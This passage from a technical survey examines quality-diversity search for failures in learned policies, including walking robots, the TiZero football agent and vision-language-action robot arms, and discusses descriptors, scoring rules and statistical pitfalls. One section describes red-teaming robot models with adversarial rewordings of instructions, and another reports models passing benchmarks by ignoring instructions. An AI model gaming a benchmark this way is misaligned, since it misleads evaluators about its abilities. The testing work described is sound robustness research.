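Each terrain needed 20 runs because tiny differences in the robot's starting state could lead to very different outcomes. The score is the average total penalty, with deductions when the runs differ. This favours terrains where the robot fails in the same way every time, which are the most useful for debugging. But a terrain that makes Cassie fall in only one run out of 20 loses 1.9 points compared with one that always does, and the average score in the archive was only about 4.7. An auditor worried about rare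 accidents might not want that deduction.

Most interestingly, Cassie consistently veered to one side when it crossed a narrow platform. This happened only at a specific platform width, so tests on hand-crafted ground might well have missed it. Cassie also fell off a high platform and failed to land properly. ANYmal got stuck against one obstacle, and walked astride another while repeatedly knocking a rear leg against it.

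The researchers then continued training three copies of each policy on different ground and compared them. A run counted as a success if neither the robot's pelvis nor its body hit anything. On "hard random" ground, every bump or hollow is at its maximum height or depth.

| Robot and test ground | Trained further on hand-crafted ground | Half hard random | Half from the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
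| Cassie, hand-crafted | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, from the archive | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal, hand-crafted | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, from the archive | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

The first column is the closest to the original policies, and it shows that an average success rate can be misleading. A Cassie policy that succeeded in 99.7% of runs on familiar terrain failed in about a quarter of runs on terrain from the archive.

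Even without a guided search, though, a tester could have found plenty of falls by making the random terrain harsher. On hard random ground the same policy failed 7.2% of the time, 24 times as often as on hand-crafted ground. The veering is a better argument for the grid, because a test that counts only falls can miss it, while an axis for turning errors makes it easy to see.

The researchers acknowledge that some generated terrains may be impossible to cross. Most of the falls seem to have been avoidable, however, because the policy trained on part of the archive succeeded in 95.7% of runs on terrains from the rest of it (last column). A robot that stood still would also count as a success, but this policy also had a higher average reward than the one trained only on hand-crafted ground (29.9 against 25.7).

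The improvement on hard random ground is stronger evidence that the retraining worked, because those test terrains did not come from the search. In the walker experiment by Kang and colleagues, retraining on crashes found by the search had increased the number of crashes found by random testing. Here it made the robots safer on random ground too, although the study did not run a new search against the retrained policies.

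### Football positions and regret

TiZero is a learned policy that plays 11-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. One neural network controls all ten outfield players, and the game controls the goalkeeper. *TiZero* (2023) reports that after 45 days of training, the policy won 85.0% of its matches against a set of strong opponents and lost 6.5%. It also ranked first on a public leaderboard, with a win rate of 95.8%.

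*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for positions that TiZero plays badly. The method, MADRID, uses a variant of MAP-Elites in which each scenario sets the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play ends after a goal or 128 steps, whichever comes first, while a full match lasts 3,000 steps.

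A search for low returns would tend to collect positions in which any team would concede. MADRID instead searches for high *regret*, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve and what the tested policy achieves. Write *V*(A, B) for team A's average result against team B from a given position, counting 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. Then

regret = *V*(best team, TiZero) − *V*(TiZero, TiZero)

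TiZero's regret is zero if even the best team would concede from the same position, or if both teams would score from an easy chance. Regret is high only where a better choice was available, so measuring it also checks whether a failure was avoidable.

Nobody knows the best possible policy, so MADRID uses a *reference policy* in its place. If the reference scores in three games out of four from some position, and TiZero playing against itself scores in one out of four, the estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference, so the true regret is at least this large, apart from sampling error due to playing only four games.

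*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on MADRID, also uses regret to train agents. It argues for keeping the largest regret small, so that an agent performs reasonably in every setting. Training for a high average would let excellent results in some settings offset disastrous ones in others.

The grid has three axes. Two give the ball's position, with the pitch divided into 160 areas, and the third gives the reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero. In about 70%, the reference scored against it within the 128 steps.

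TiZero's high average performance hid these weaknesses. Even from random positions, it did slightly better on average than the reference policies, so the average regret was just below zero. Neither match results nor tests from random positions would have suggested that an older version of TiZero could beat it so often from selected positions.

Comparing MADRID with the near-zero result for random positions overstates what the search adds, however, because that result is a plain average, while MADRID reports the worst position it found in each cell. The study's other baseline is a better comparison because it also draws every position at random but keeps the one with the highest regret in each cell. It did almost as well as MADRID at first and fell behind only later, when MADRID could build on the positions it had already found. Much of the early gain therefore came from keeping the worst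 results rather than from mutation.

Some of the recorded regret is probably luck. Suppose TiZero and a reference each score half the time from some position. There is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference scores in all four of its games and TiZero in none of its four. The archive would then record a regret of 1 for a position where the true difference is zero. A search that tries thousands of positions will produce such flukes, and its replacement rule tends to keep them. Replaying the stored positions with new random seeds would remove most of these flukes.

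The faults reported in TiZero are too specific to be flukes. It often passes to players who are clearly offside, and in some positions it shoots into its own goal. Its players always sprint, so they are poor at stopping an opponent who moves slowly with the ball. In one case, three defenders let such an attacker walk past them and score.

The axes for the ball's position contributed little to these discoveries. High regret appeared all over the pitch, though on average it was higher near the goal that the reference was attacking. The researchers identified the faults by watching the positions with the highest regret. The axis for reference policies was more informative. With the simple bots as references, TiZero's most common fault was hesitating before a shot, while the bots shot at once and scored. The bots also passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero tended not to do.

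It is less clear how much these faults matter in a match. The search can put each of 20 players anywhere on the pitch, so some of its positions might never arise from a normal kick-off. An own goal from a position that never arises would not affect TiZero's win rate. Constant sprinting and offside passes are more likely to matter because they don't depend on one strange arrangement of players, though someone who watched ordinary matches closely might have noticed them without any search.

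## Tests of robot models that follow language instructions

A vision-language-action model is a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "push the Coke can", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text and fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. The model typically gets no reward at each step, so a tester has only the success or failure of each run to guide a search.

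Two studies that Nikolaidis co-wrote in 2026 use quality-diversity search to find failures in robot models that follow language instructions. One changes the scene in front of the robot, and the other changes the wording of the instruction.

### Searching over scenes

Zhao and colleagues call their method Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation). They tested three models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-Spatial, a standard set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each round of the search goes like this:

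1. Draw eight scenes. Each is a list of 25 numbers, which include the positions of the objects.
2. Repair any scene that contradicts the instruction. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, there has to be a bowl next to the plate.
3. Run the model four times in each scene. The score is the share of runs that fail, except that a scene in which all four fail scores zero.
4. Place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells according to the model's internal activations.
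5. Use the scores to decide where to draw the next eight scenes.

The activations come from a layer near the model's output and consist of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. The researchers reduce them to two *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most over a sample of scenes. The two components retain about half of the variation.

Step 5 uses CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best of them, and stretches the distribution in the directions that have worked (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). By itself, CMA-ES tends to settle in one region.

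Q-DEG prevents this by using CMA-MAE, the search with rising cell thresholds that Bhatt and colleagues ran on the joystick task. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, give the rule by which a cell's threshold *t* rises after a score *f* exceeds it:

*t* ← (1 − α) · *t* + α · *f*

Q-DEG sets α, which controls how quickly a cell's threshold rises, to 0.1. If α were 0, the threshold would never move and the search would behave like plain CMA-ES. If α were 1, the threshold would rise immediately to the best score so far, and a second scene that was equally bad for the model would earn no credit. Suppose the thresholds start at zero and the search keeps finding scenes that score 0.75 in the same cell. After eleven of them, a twelfth is worth less than a scene scoring only 0.25 in an unvisited cell. Q-DEG also subtracts a penalty for the size of any repair,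 which steers the search away from scenes that contradict the instruction.

The gradual rise helps here because four runs can produce only four scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), so ties are common. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that when every candidate has the same score, CMA-MAE moves towards the cells it has visited least.

A candidate only has to beat a cell's threshold to enter, so it can replace a higher-scoring entry. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore kept the best entry for each cell separately in their own comparisons, and an auditor should do the same.

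### Why 38% success is not a 62% failure rate

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two baselines: randomization, which draws scenes close to the default one, and plain CMA-ES, which looks for failures without trying to make them varied. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes, which could fill at most 8% of the grid.

From each method's results, the researchers took the scenes in which the model had failed at least once and succeeded at least once. They set aside a fifth of these for evaluation. The original models had the following success rates:

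| Model | Default tasks | Scenes from randomization | Scenes from CMA-ES | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

A developer who saw only the first column would not know these other scenes existed, so the high average did hide failures. But the researchers chose those scenes because they contained failures, so the remaining columns do not estimate how often the models fail.

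The selection rule largely determines the range of the results. A scene is included only if one, two or three of its four runs fail, so its success rate in those runs is 75%, 50% or 25%. All but one of the figures in the last three columns are between 25% and 75%, and the exception is 77.4%. The table would look much the same however common such scenes are among those the robot will meet.

A scene can also be selected by chance. A model that fails 2% of the time in every scene has about an 8% chance of failing at least once in four runs, so about 60 of 800 scenes would appear to be hard. New runs would show that they aren't, since the model would again succeed 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the scenes with four trials each, and the 77.4% success rate must have come from new runs, because the rate in the runs used for selection could be at most 75%. The low success rates are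 therefore good evidence that many of the scenes really are hard for these models.

The table also can't be used to rank the search methods. π0-FAST did worse on scenes from randomization than on scenes from Q-DEG, even though the random scenes were closer to the default. It is fairer to compare the number and variety of scenes each method found. Q-DEG and CMA-ES found similar numbers of qualifying scenes on two of the models, and Q-DEG found more on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. On all three models, Q-DEG's scenes looked more different from one another, as measured by running pictures of them through a separate image-recognition network. The CMA-ES scenes clustered around a few configurations.

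A success rate is easier to interpret when the testers decide in advance what to change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered LIBERO's scenes in seven ways and tested ten models on each. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 97.1% on the original scenes. It fell only to 92.4% with new background textures, but to 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. These rates apply to a stated set of tests, which may not resemble any real kitchen.

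The results also go out of date quickly. On the same benchmark, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds 96.2% of the time when the arm starts in a different pose, compared with about 90% for the best competing model. An archive built against OpenVLA-OFT shows little about either model.

### Scenes in which the model always fails

Scoring a scene zero when all four runs fail steers the search away from the failures an auditor would most want to know about.

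If the model fails in a given scene with probability *p*, the expected share of failed runs is *p*. The rule removes the case in which all four fail, which has probability *p*⁴ and would have scored 1. The expected score is therefore

*p* − *p*⁴

The expected score is largest when *p* is about 0.63. A scene in which the model fails 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.24, about the same as a scene in which it fails 25% of the time. In the first scene, the model also has a 66% chance of failing all four runs, which gives the scene a score of zero.

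The rule makes sense for training because Q-DEG improves a model by having it imitate its own successful runs in difficult scenes, and a scene without a success provides nothing to imitate. A success also proves that the task is possible in that scene. Without the rule, the search could fill the archive with scenes in which the bowl is out of reach or hidden from the camera.

An auditor, unlike the study, would want to count scenes that can be solved but where the model always fails. In a side experiment, the researchers drew all 25 numbers uniformly from their permitted ranges. The models failed consistently in most of the resulting scenes, so few qualified. After 3,200 runs, the average number of qualifying scenes was 179 for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0 for π0-FAST. π0-FAST had the lowest count because it failed so consistently, but someone who took these as counts of weaknesses would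 conclude that it was the safest of the three.

An auditor can easily fix this by storing the scenes with four failures in a separate archive and then checking whether they are solvable. One way to check is to run the other two models in them, much as Kang and colleagues use a second policy. If all three models fail in a scene, a person could check it by steering the simulated arm.

### Fine-tuning on the discovered scenes

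Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its successful runs in the scenes that each method had found. These are the success rates before and after fine-tuning with Q-DEG:

| Evaluated on | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Scenes from randomization | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Scenes from CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
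| Scenes from Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Q-DEG had a higher average across the four rows than either baseline on every model. Its lead over CMA-ES was wide on OpenVLA-OFT (79.2% against 64.8%) and narrow on π0.5 (80.9% against 79.1%). Training on uniformly drawn scenes, which the researchers considered a poor method, still raised the average for π0.5 from 67.2% to about 75.7%, so much of the benefit for that model came from training on unfamiliar scenes of any kind.

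After fine-tuning, all three models did worse on the default tasks. π0.5's failure rate on them rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will meet scenes like those in the archive, which the archive does not measure. If the robot met only default scenes and scenes like Q-DEG's, the fine-tuned π0.5 would succeed more often overall than the original as long as at least 6% of the scenes were like Q-DEG's. For π0-FAST, which gained 1.3 percentage points on Q-DEG's scenes and lost 7.2 on the default tasks, that share would have to be at least about 85%.

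As with the walking robots, the evaluation scenes came from searches for failures in the original models, so the results show only that the fine-tuned models handle many of those failures.

For the trials on a real arm, the researchers built simulated copies of two tasks: grabbing the bowl at the centre of the table and grabbing the one next to the plate. They trained a version of π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, then fine-tuned a separate copy on what each method found in 832 simulated runs. They tested each resulting model in 20 real trials per task and counted a trial as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes.

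The model fine-tuned with Q-DEG reached the correct bowl more consistently than the others. The original model often moved to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl next to the plate, and the CMA-ES version often ended up to the lower right of that bowl. Such errors would be expected from a model that has partly memorised where to go. With 20 trials per model, though, a difference between two success rates near 50% could plausibly be due to chance unless it is at least about 30 percentage points. The trials also used the two ordinary tasks, so they don't test whether the failures in the archive happen on a real arm.

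### Searching over wordings

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches over phrasings of the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. Models may be sensitive to phrasing because they were trained on so little variety in it. LIBERO, for instance, has many demonstrations of each task but only one instruction per task.

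Q-DIG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Instruction Generation) has an archive of eight cells, one for each style of wording. The styles include slang, uncommon vocabulary, needless adverbs and step-by-step instructions. To create a mutation, the method gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene and an instruction from the archive, and prompts it for ten new versions in a chosen style. It does this five times and keeps the set of ten whose members differ most from one another. The robot model then attempts the task several times with each version, and GPT-4o classifies the version by its actual style.

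The score is *p*(1 − *p*), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where *p* is the probability of failure. It is highest for a wording that fails half the time. The researchers chose it to discourage wordings so strange that no user would say them, but it also gives zero to a natural wording that always fails.

An auditor also can't tell from the score whether the robot fails more or less than half the time with a given wording. In the archive for "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the cell for needless adverbs has a score of 0.64. The robot could have failed 20% or 80% of the time, and an auditor would need to know which.

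Trials on a real arm show what this scoring could have missed. The researchers generated wordings in simulation for the task "push the coke can" and gave them to a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on real demonstrations. The study's project page lists the wordings and results:

| Wording | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
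| Locate the can, reach for it, touch it, push it gently | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| A long, chatty request to move the can "with some force, please" | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Five short commands, ending with "retract arm" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The simulation predicted the order of difficulty well. But the most damaging wording stood out in the search only because the simulated robot sometimes succeeded with it. If the simulated robot had failed all ten trials, as the real robot did, the wording would have scored zero.

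Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with two other ways of generating instructions. One asks a language model to rephrase the original instruction. The other, from *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), uses the wordings that failed most often as examples for the next round, so it keeps those that always fail.

On LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that start from the same scene, Q-DIG covered 97% of the eight styles, against 36% for rephrasing and 33% for embodied red teaming. This is to be expected, since only Q-DIG was told to aim for those styles. Its instructions were no more varied than the others on a measure based on overlapping words. Forty people ranked Q-DIG's wordings as the most human-like of the three, with an average rank of 1.67 against 2.10 for rephrasing and 2.24 for embodied red teaming. This result is more useful for an audit, because a failure matters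 more if people are likely to phrase the request that way.

The researchers also fine-tuned three models on existing demonstrations paired with the discovered wordings. On the real arm, successes with the "aluminum beverage container" wording rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, although the model had not been trained on that wording.

In simulation, fine-tuning on Q-DIG wordings helped mostly with wordings of the same kind. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 63.9% to 88.9% on new Q-DIG wordings, but only from 66.2% to 66.9% on wordings from embodied red teaming. Fine-tuning on the embodied red teaming wordings gave a higher average over all the test instructions, 87.3% compared with 82.1% for Q-DIG. For π0.5, the results of all three methods were within half a percentage point of one another.

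### Passing the test by ignoring the instruction

Srikanth and colleagues also tried LIBERO-Spatial, the tasks Zhao and colleagues used, but found that the models could solve them from the images alone. Each task has its own starting arrangement, so a model can recognise the arrangement and repeat the movements that go with it.

Fei and colleagues gave the models a blank instruction, and on one set of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the normal one. They then changed the request, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep picking up the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a similar weakness in vision. Models that succeed on more than 90% of the standard tasks fail almost completely when the objects are in new positions.

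A search over rewordings can't detect a model that ignores its instructions, because every rewording describes the same task. Such a model passes them all, so its archive contains no failures in any style. To find the fault, an auditor has to include instructions for different tasks in the same scene, with an oracle that checks whether the robot did the new task.

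## How the choice of descriptors decides what is seen

Testing more rewordings of the instructions would not reveal a robot that ignores them, because that gap in the audit comes from the archive's axes. Other descriptors also leave gaps, and some can hide unsafe behaviour in an archive that looks full.

In this example, which uses made-up figures, a hospital delivery robot runs a fixed learned policy. The tester's two axes are corridor width and the walking speed of an oncoming person. The score is the return, which rises as the robot nears the ward and falls with delays and contact. Each cell keeps the scenario with the lowest return.

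### Two failures in one cell

In a narrow corridor with a fast walker, the robot scrapes along the wall and jams, for a return of −60. In another scenario with the same corridor width and walking speed, it rolls over the person's foot and then completes the delivery, for a return of −20. Both scenarios belong in the same cell, so the archive keeps only the scrape, which has the lower return, regardless of which one the search finds first. The developer sees that the robot is bad at following walls, but not that it ran over someone's foot.

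If the developer fixes the wall-following and runs a new search, the injury may appear in the archive because the scrape no longer occupies the cell. But each failure then appears only after the previous one is repaired, so a developer who deploys the robot after the first repair never sees the next failure.

A finer grid would separate the two scenarios only if they differed in width or speed. If they differ only in which side of the corridor the person walks on, they share a cell however small the cells are.

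### A danger with no axis

Suppose the robot's camera misses anyone shorter than about 90 centimetres. The search can mutate the person's height, but height is not an axis of the archive.

The robot slows down for adults but not for small children, so its return is usually a little higher with a child in the corridor, say 210 instead of 190. Each cell keeps the scenario with the lowest return, so scenarios with adults replace scenarios with children. Soon the search generates new scenarios almost entirely from ones with adults, and it has few chances to reach the one in which a child steps in front of the robot. Random testing would at least keep sampling scenarios with children at a constant rate.

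If height were a third axis, scenarios with the shortest people would have their own cells. Scenarios with adults could not replace them, so the search would keep selecting some of them as parents for new scenarios.

A missing axis matters less when the return falls as the danger grows. Neither of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's axes measured alignment, but they still found the failure with two bottles in line because the arm took longer in that arrangement. If the simulator contains only adults, adding an axis for height will not test the policy on children.

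One safeguard is to spend part of the budget on tests that ignore the descriptors and spread out over the settings. Lin and colleagues propose a method that does this, and its tests were more widely spread than random ones on every task they tried.

### A low return that does no harm

In one scenario, a reflection on the floor looks like an obstacle, so the robot stands still until time runs out and gets a return of 40. In another scenario from the same cell, it passes a person at full speed, 10 centimetres away, and delivers on time for a return of 180. The 180 could already include a 30-point penalty for coming too close.

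The archive keeps the case in which the robot stood still, and an oracle that checks only for a completed delivery would lead to the same choice. This choice also skews the search toward more ways of making the robot stop, because the next mutations start from the reflection.

The return can be a poor measure of danger because its designers chose the weights on its terms for training. A weight large enough to train a policy to keep its distance most of the time may still be far too small to rank episodes by how dangerous they were.

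### Changing the score and keeping more episodes

The direct remedy is to score scenarios by harm. *DeepHyperion* does something close to this for a simulated self-driving car, whose neural network learned to steer by imitating an autopilot. If *w* is the width of the lane and *d* is the car's distance from the lane's centre, the score is the smallest value of

*w*/2 − *d*

during the drive. It falls steadily as the car drifts and turns negative when the car leaves the lane, so the search gets guidance well before a failure. (The car's position is its centre of mass, so at a score of zero about half of the car is already over the line.)

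For the hospital robot, the score could be the smallest gap to a person. But passing 10 centimetres from someone is much worse at full speed than at low speed, and the score also doesn't count a dropped tray of medicines. A single safety score still has to rank different harms, and when two fall in the same cell, the lower-ranked one can again be lost.

A tester could instead keep one archive per hazard and enter every episode in all of them. This needs no extra simulation per episode, but the available mutations have to be divided among the hazards.

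Keeping several entries per cell helps when different scenarios share a cell. In Zhao and colleagues' formulation, a cell can hold several scenes, but only the highest failure rate among them counts towards the total that the search maximises, so similar scenes cannot inflate it. An auditor must still choose which entries to keep carefully, because the ten worst scenarios in a cell may be near-copies of one wall scrape. Reserving a place for each kind of outcome, such as touching a wall, touching a person or stopping, would preserve the injury, and is equivalent to adding an axis for the outcome.

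Logging every episode takes little more than disk space and lets a tester sort the same episodes into a new grid later without rerunning the simulator. *DeepHyperion* uses its record of all generated inputs to calculate the share of failures in each cell. It highlights a cell if that share is above 80% and the lower end of a confidence interval is above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight inputs that all fail are enough for a cell to be highlighted.

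Those eight may be mutations of one another, in which case the interval is too narrow. A log also contains only what the search ran. It would include the near miss that the stationary robot replaced in the archive, but no run with a child in the corridor, because the search never tried one.

### Four pairs of axes on the walking robot

Mazouni and colleagues tested how much the choice of descriptors matters by repeating their 2024 Bipedal Walker experiment with four pairs of descriptors, keeping the policy and the budget of 5,000 tests the same. The descriptors, taken from earlier work on finding different ways to walk, include the robot's distance from the goal, the tilt of its body, the force at its joints, the angle and speed of its hips, and whether both feet are off the ground.

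MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair of descriptors. Novelty Search, which ignores the return, ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to about 90% more.

The researchers explain the difference by how much each method depends on its descriptors. Novelty Search is guided only by the descriptors, while MAP-Elites also searches for low returns, which do not change with the axes. MAP-Elites is also steadier partly because the first 1,000 of its 5,000 tests are random whatever the axes are. Among the remaining 4,000, the gain must have ranged from about 14% to 38%.

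This is reassuring about the number of failures, but we can infer little from it about which failures an archive leaves out. The experiment did not compare the failures themselves, and two archives could contain equally many without sharing any. The number of failing cells also barely changed between pairs, and for every pair it was about the same as with random testing.

All four descriptor pairs came from a list that specialists had designed for this robot, so the experiment shows only how results change when a tester swaps one reasonable pair for another. It did not test the effect of choosing the axes badly or leaving out the most important one. A tester also could not have known in advance which pair would give 30% and which 11.5%.

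*DeepHyperion* shows a larger effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. In an hour, the search found an average of 7,292 misclassified images with rotation and boldness as axes, 2,658 with discontinuity and boldness, and 1,163 with rotation and discontinuity. The network and the score were the same each time, so the choice of axes changed the number of misclassified images found by a factor of about six.

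### Axes that people chose and checked

Testers usually pick descriptors by intuition. *DeepHyperion* instead has people look at sample inputs, name the features that distinguish them, and rate each sample on those features. They discuss any large disagreements. The researchers then write several formulas for each feature and keep the one that best matches the ratings.

The four researchers did the ratings themselves. Three rated 630 digits, and all four rated 440 roads for the self-driving car. A correlation of 1 would mean that a formula matched their ratings perfectly.

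| Feature | Formula | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity | Total distance between successive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Digits: boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Digits: rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the lit pixels | 0.43 |
| Digits: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Roads: orientation | Number of 10-degree compass sectors covered | 0.66 |
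| Roads: complexity | Number of turns | 0.63 |
| Roads: smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 0.58 |

They dropped the smoothness of digits, on which the raters had also often disagreed. The check is useful mainly because it can keep a tester from building an archive on an axis labelled "smoothness" that measures something else. Even the axes they kept match their names only loosely. A correlation of 0.43 means the formula accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how rotated the digits looked to people.

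The procedure finds features that vary among the samples, which may not be the ones that cause accidents. Every road in the study was plain asphalt on a clear day, so nobody who looked at the samples would have named fog or ice. Safety auditors would do better to start from a list of possible accidents, ask what would make each one more likely, and then use the *DeepHyperion* check to see whether the formulas measure those factors.

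The study also compared axes that describe the road with axes that describe how the car drove. The failures filled a clear region of the grid when one axis was the car's average distance from the lane centre and the other was either the variation in its steering or the tightest bend. No such region appeared when the axes were two features of the road, the number of turns and the tightest bend. *DeepHyperion* suggests that behavioural features may better characterise what triggers a failure.

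It is hard to be sure of that from these maps, because a failure here means leaving the lane, and a car that drives far from the lane centre on average is already close to failing. The axis therefore partly measures the same thing as the oracle. The road features are also more practical, because an operator can keep the car off roads with tight bends but cannot choose roads by how far the car will drift on them.

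The number of failing cells is no better a guide to which axes to use. It ranged from about 10 to 53 across the five pairs of axes, while the total number of failures ranged only from 140 to 213 and varied widely between runs. Most of the fivefold difference therefore reflects how each pair of axes spreads the failures across cells.

### Axes computed from where the policy goes

Researchers have tried to avoid having people choose the descriptors at all. Several of their methods start from the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action.

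In *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, Feiden and Garcke (2025) calculate the occupancy measure by dividing the possible combinations of state and action into bins, running one episode, and recording the share of steps that fall in each bin. With 50 bins, an episode becomes a list of 50 shares that add up to one. They then scatter reference points across the space of such lists and assign each episode to the cell of the nearest point.

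They used this descriptor to search for policies that could walk or get through a maze. It was competitive with descriptors designed for each of their four tasks, and it beat an established generic descriptor on one task and matched it on the other three. They judged each search by the best policy it found, because coverage cannot be compared between archives with different cells. They warn that a search may fail completely if its descriptor does not reflect the obstacles in the task.

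Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, avoid bins. Their method calculates the axes as follows:

1. Create a few hundred or more cosine waves with random directions and offsets, and evaluate each wave at every step's state and action. This turns a step into a long list of numbers, φ(*s*, *a*).
2. Combine the steps of an episode into a discounted sum, (1 − γ) · Σ γ^*t* · φ(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*), where *t* is the number of the step and γ is slightly below 1. Average this over several episodes.
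3. Find the few directions along which these lists vary most among the policies in the archive, with more weight on policies with high returns. Those directions become the axes.
4. Recalculate the axes from time to time as the archive fills.

The random waves are a way to compare whole distributions. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, with enough waves and samples, the distance between two lists approximates a standard distance between the corresponding occupancy measures.

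When the policies AutoQD found were placed in a grid with hand-designed axes, AutoQD had a higher QD-score on all six simulated robots than a search that had used those axes from the start. On Bipedal Walker, its score was more than three times as high. It did less well by other measures on two robots. On one of these, a two-legged robot, AutoQD's own axes put too much emphasis on the joints at the feet, and the search missed gaits in which the robot lifts its whole leg.

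Both methods search for policies, so an auditor would have to change them. AutoQD gives more weight to high returns, so its axes describe differences among good policies. An audit should give more weight to dangerous episodes, or the axes may distinguish many kinds of safe delivery and group all the accidents together.

A deeper problem with using occupancy for safety is that accidents are short. If the hospital robot is dangerously close to someone for 5 steps out of 1,000, those steps make up only 0.5% of its occupancy. An average over time can hide a brief danger, just as an average return can hide a rare one. Discounting makes this worse for late accidents, because with γ = 0.99, step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the first step.

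Occupancy also omits the order of events. A robot that goes from an isolation ward to the kitchen has nearly the same occupancy as one that goes to the kitchen first, but only the former could carry an infection from the ward into the food.

Mazouni and colleagues (2026) conclude that quality-diversity testing can also work with generic axes built from repeated runs of each scenario. Such an axis could record how much the return varies between runs. It would be useful for finding scenarios in which a policy is unpredictable, but it would not separate a robot that always hits the wall from one that always hits a person.

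### Axes from the policy's activations

Zhao and colleagues fitted the two axes of their archive to the robot model's activations in 32 slightly altered scenes for each of ten tasks. The two axes capture about half of the variance, and each additional axis would add much less.

The axes capture half of the variance in the activations, but variance does not measure danger. If lighting changes the activations a lot and a hand near the gripper changes them only slightly, the axes will describe the lighting. The researchers say that the reduction may discard information relevant to the task. They also fitted the axes to scenes close to the default ones, so anything that matters only in more unusual scenes had little influence on the fit.

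The activations come from the start of each run, so two scenes that produce similar activations share a cell, even if one run ends in a dropped bowl and the other in a collision.

Descriptors based on a policy network's activations can hide its blind spots. If the network does not respond to a small child in the camera image, its activations are almost the same with the child as without. The two scenes then share a cell, even though an auditor needs to tell them apart. A descriptor calculated from the simulator's record of where people are would avoid this problem.

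### A surface that does not depend on the tested policy

Betten and colleagues calculate their two axes from a set of policies that all start in the same state. One axis measures how much the states they go on to encounter differ between policies. The other measures how confident the policies are in that starting state, using the entropy of their action probabilities. Entropy is low when a policy strongly prefers one action and high when it rates several about equally.

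The researchers call the resulting grid a general descriptor surface, because the same two formulas work for any task in which policies output probabilities. Engineers can also use its axes to find situations in which policies are confident but wrong, since these fall in cells with high confidence and many failures.

They tested the surface on small versions of four Atari games, with 15 policies to select the tests and 20 others to evaluate them. For comparison, they took the 2,500 hardest tests without regard to variety. The measure of variety was the number of distinct observations per test:

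| Game | 2,500 hardest tests | One test per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |

The grid increased variety in three games but slightly reduced it in Breakout. The researchers suggest that the general axes may describe Breakout poorly, or that its hardest tests were already varied. Breakout is also the simplest of the four games, with three actions and no randomness.

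A developer can keep the same grid when the policy changes, but not every test is worth reusing, because many failures are specific to one policy. Betten and colleagues took solvable tests that MDPFuzz had found using a single Breakout policy and ran them on 20 evaluation policies, which failed them 23.5% of the time on average. In Space Invaders, the average was 87.7%. Selecting tests that many policies had failed raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

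The drawback for an audit is that this approach selects weaknesses that many policies share and gives a low score to an accident that only the policy about to be deployed would cause.

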